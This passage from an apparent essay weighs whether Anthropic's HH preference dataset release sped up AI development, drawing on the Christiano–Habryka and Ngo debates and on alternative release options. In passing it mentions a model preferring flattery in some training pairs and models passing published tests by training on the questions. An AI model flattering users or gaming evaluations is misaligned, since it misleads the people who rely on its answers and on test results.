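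Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated partly by safety, so he wasn't a good example of what the rest of the industry would have done. Habryka wanted to see a laboratory without ties to Christiano's circle develop RLHF independently. He discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

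The $10 billion figure depended partly on what counted as investment. Christiano at first found it unreasonable, but Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year and that new products caused half of the variation. New products would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that.

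Christiano was then willing to accept the figure as a 2–5% increase in total investment. He thought this might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and so speed it up three to five times as much per dollar as the average investment.

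The two men roughly agreed on the amount of money, but their time estimates differed by a factor of four to eight. Neither had a tested way to convert investment into progress. Another commenter thought even the total was too high and calculated that a company spending an extra $50 billion in a year would have to hire about 55,000 people. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after a report that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

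He also saw Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test of the disagreement. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and he thought its erratic behaviour made it commercially unviable. One respondent blamed poor training, noting that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF hadn't. The case therefore doesn't show how well a carefully made supervised chatbot would have worked.

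Christiano thought there were stronger objections to his work than the one about RLHF and ChatGPT. Much of the research meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers could have studied something else while others developed the technique. He also thought safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train language models in the first place than by working on RLHF.

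### Which of their points apply to a dataset

Christiano and Habryka were arguing about a training technique and a product, which both differ from a data release. Habryka's $10 billion figure is almost no evidence about the effect of releasing the HH data, because OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT even if Anthropic had published nothing. ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT and WebGPT, which OpenAI had trained mainly on human judgements it collected itself.

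Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF may have been wrong about the best commercial assistants, but it fits open-weight models of early 2023 such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which used supervised fine-tuning alone.

His argument that others would have done the work is also stronger for data than for the technique. Habryka could reasonably say that the early RLHF teams were nearly all connected with people worried about AI safety. The alternatives to Anthropic's pairs came from a much wider range of people, including Reddit voters, Open Assistant volunteers and paid annotators. But some of the best substitutes, such as ChatGPT conversations and GPT-4's ratings, were available only because OpenAI had already trained those models with RLHF. The ease of replacing the data therefore doesn't show that the technique would have been easy to replace.

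Habryka's concern about the number of developers applies most clearly. Apart from shortening the time to powerful AI, his main worry about ChatGPT was that it would bring in more companies and make regulation harder. A free, permissively licensed dataset does help more people build assistants, which was part of its purpose.

He also argued that safety data is hard to separate from commercial data. Examples of harmful requests and less harmful replies are valuable to a company whose main worry is that its chatbot will embarrass it, so the harmless half of the HH data can also speed up product development.

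The overhang argument applies only weakly to the HH files. When nobody has tried a technique, people can underestimate what a model is capable of and may be surprised when someone uses it. By April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers showing what preference training could do, so withholding the files would have delayed some developers but wouldn't have kept anyone from knowing what the technique could do.

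### What they and others concluded later

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano was more openly critical of acceleration. He thought slower AI development would be good on the whole and that the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful in that respect. But he considered the publicity less harmful than a general speed-up, because governments had started to prepare. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel out half or perhaps two thirds of the delay, leaving a gain of four to six months.

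Christiano also explained when alignment research could do more harm than good. Giving it up to slow AI down could make sense only if the extra time were useful for something other than alignment, such as passing laws or preparing for authoritarian misuse. He thought that such preparations were under way by 2023 and that this made delay more valuable. He still believed that alignment research would considerably reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

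Christiano argued that holding back alignment has greater drawbacks than most other ways of making AI less available for misuse, and he preferred limits on computing power or on powerful AI itself. His argument is even stronger for a dataset, because withholding one would slow other developers only until they bought, generated or borrowed another, and in the meantime some would release models with less safety training.

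Ngo sided with Habryka three years later. *What just happened?* calls the launch of ChatGPT "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI". Ngo notes that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped build large language models and then applied RLHF to them. Each group could say that someone else would do it anyway, although that would most likely have been another safety-minded group.

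He is also sceptical of overhang arguments. People used them, he writes, to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would limit progress later. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every part of AI, there is no shortage left to limit it. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team agreed that the overhang arguments look bad in retrospect.

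The Anthropic researcher and Ngo disagreed about the net effect. The researcher accepted that alignment work had sped up commercialization, and said this was probably unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. But he thought Ngo had assumed, without examining the benefits, that they were close to zero. Without past safety work, he argued, models might behave more destructively or be of little use for safety research that needs judgement. He compared some of this work to that of engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that their army will also fight more effectively.

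Ngo replied that much of what had gone well was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He had already written in the essay that he wasn't confident speeding up AI had been bad for the world. His main complaint was that people who set out to make AI safer had done so much to advance it and hadn't been honest about this with themselves or others. That criticism is serious, but it doesn't show that releasing data did more harm than good.

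A comment on the forum post *a note about differential technological development* describes why such disputes are hard to settle. Researchers sometimes defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. But most of the expected benefits lie in the future, so people can reach almost any conclusion, and they have a motive to decide that their own work is good. This is a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's defence of its own release, and also to be wary of confident estimates of harm, which depend on the same unknown future.

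Hardly anyone notices when researchers withhold their work. In another comment on Ngo's essay, a member of a research group in Prague wrote that in early 2023 the group discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. He said the group got almost no credit for this and struggled to raise money and keep staff. So even if secrecy were sometimes better for the world, researchers would have strong reasons to publish.

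### Other ways to release the data

Anthropic had choices between publishing everything under an MIT licence and publishing nothing.

Anthropic could have released only the red-team comparisons and withheld nearly three quarters of the training pairs. Meta would still have had the part of the HH data that was hardest to replace, and MosaicML would have had much less reason to use the data for SFT.

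The objection to releasing only red-team comparisons is that they don't teach a model how to help. A developer with no other data would probably get an evasive assistant, though one with its own helpfulness data could mix the two, which worked well for Anthropic. If Anthropic had released only the red-team comparisons, researchers would also have lacked the pairs in which its team found a preference for flattery.

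Anthropic could instead have combined the two halves into one file without labeling which pairs came from which. A developer who loaded the data carelessly would then have trained on both, though a simple filter could have separated them again. Bai and colleagues found that large reward models learn well from almost any mixture of the two kinds of data, while small ones are more sensitive to the proportions, so an unlabeled mixture would have been hardest on small developers. It would also have made it harder to train separate models for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did.

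Collecting judgements of both helpfulness and harm on every pair, as the Peking University group later did, would have joined the two more thoroughly. It would also have cost more, and a developer could still have ignored the judgements about harm.

Anthropic could also have chosen a stricter licence, one that limited the data to research or allowed commercial use only by developers who also trained on the harmless half and published the results of safety tests. But licences mainly restrain people who already follow rules. Nvidia checked the terms of its sources carefully, so a research-only licence would probably have kept Anthropic's prompts out of Nvidia's guard models. A careless developer could have used the files anyway without mentioning them, since it's hard to tell from a finished model which data its maker used.

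Finally, Anthropic could have released evaluations instead of training data. It had already shared one, a set of comparisons that test whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. Evaluations let outsiders check a model's behaviour without giving them many examples to train on, and they are useful even to developers who have their own preference data. But they wouldn't have given Meta and Nvidia enough attacks to train their guard models, and a model can pass a published test because its developer trained it on the questions.

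Developers can also train on data published as a test set. The test portion of the HH data is large enough to train a basic reward model on it alone. Anthropic could have prevented this by keeping the test pairs private and scoring other developers' models itself, but then outsiders couldn't have found the wrong labels.
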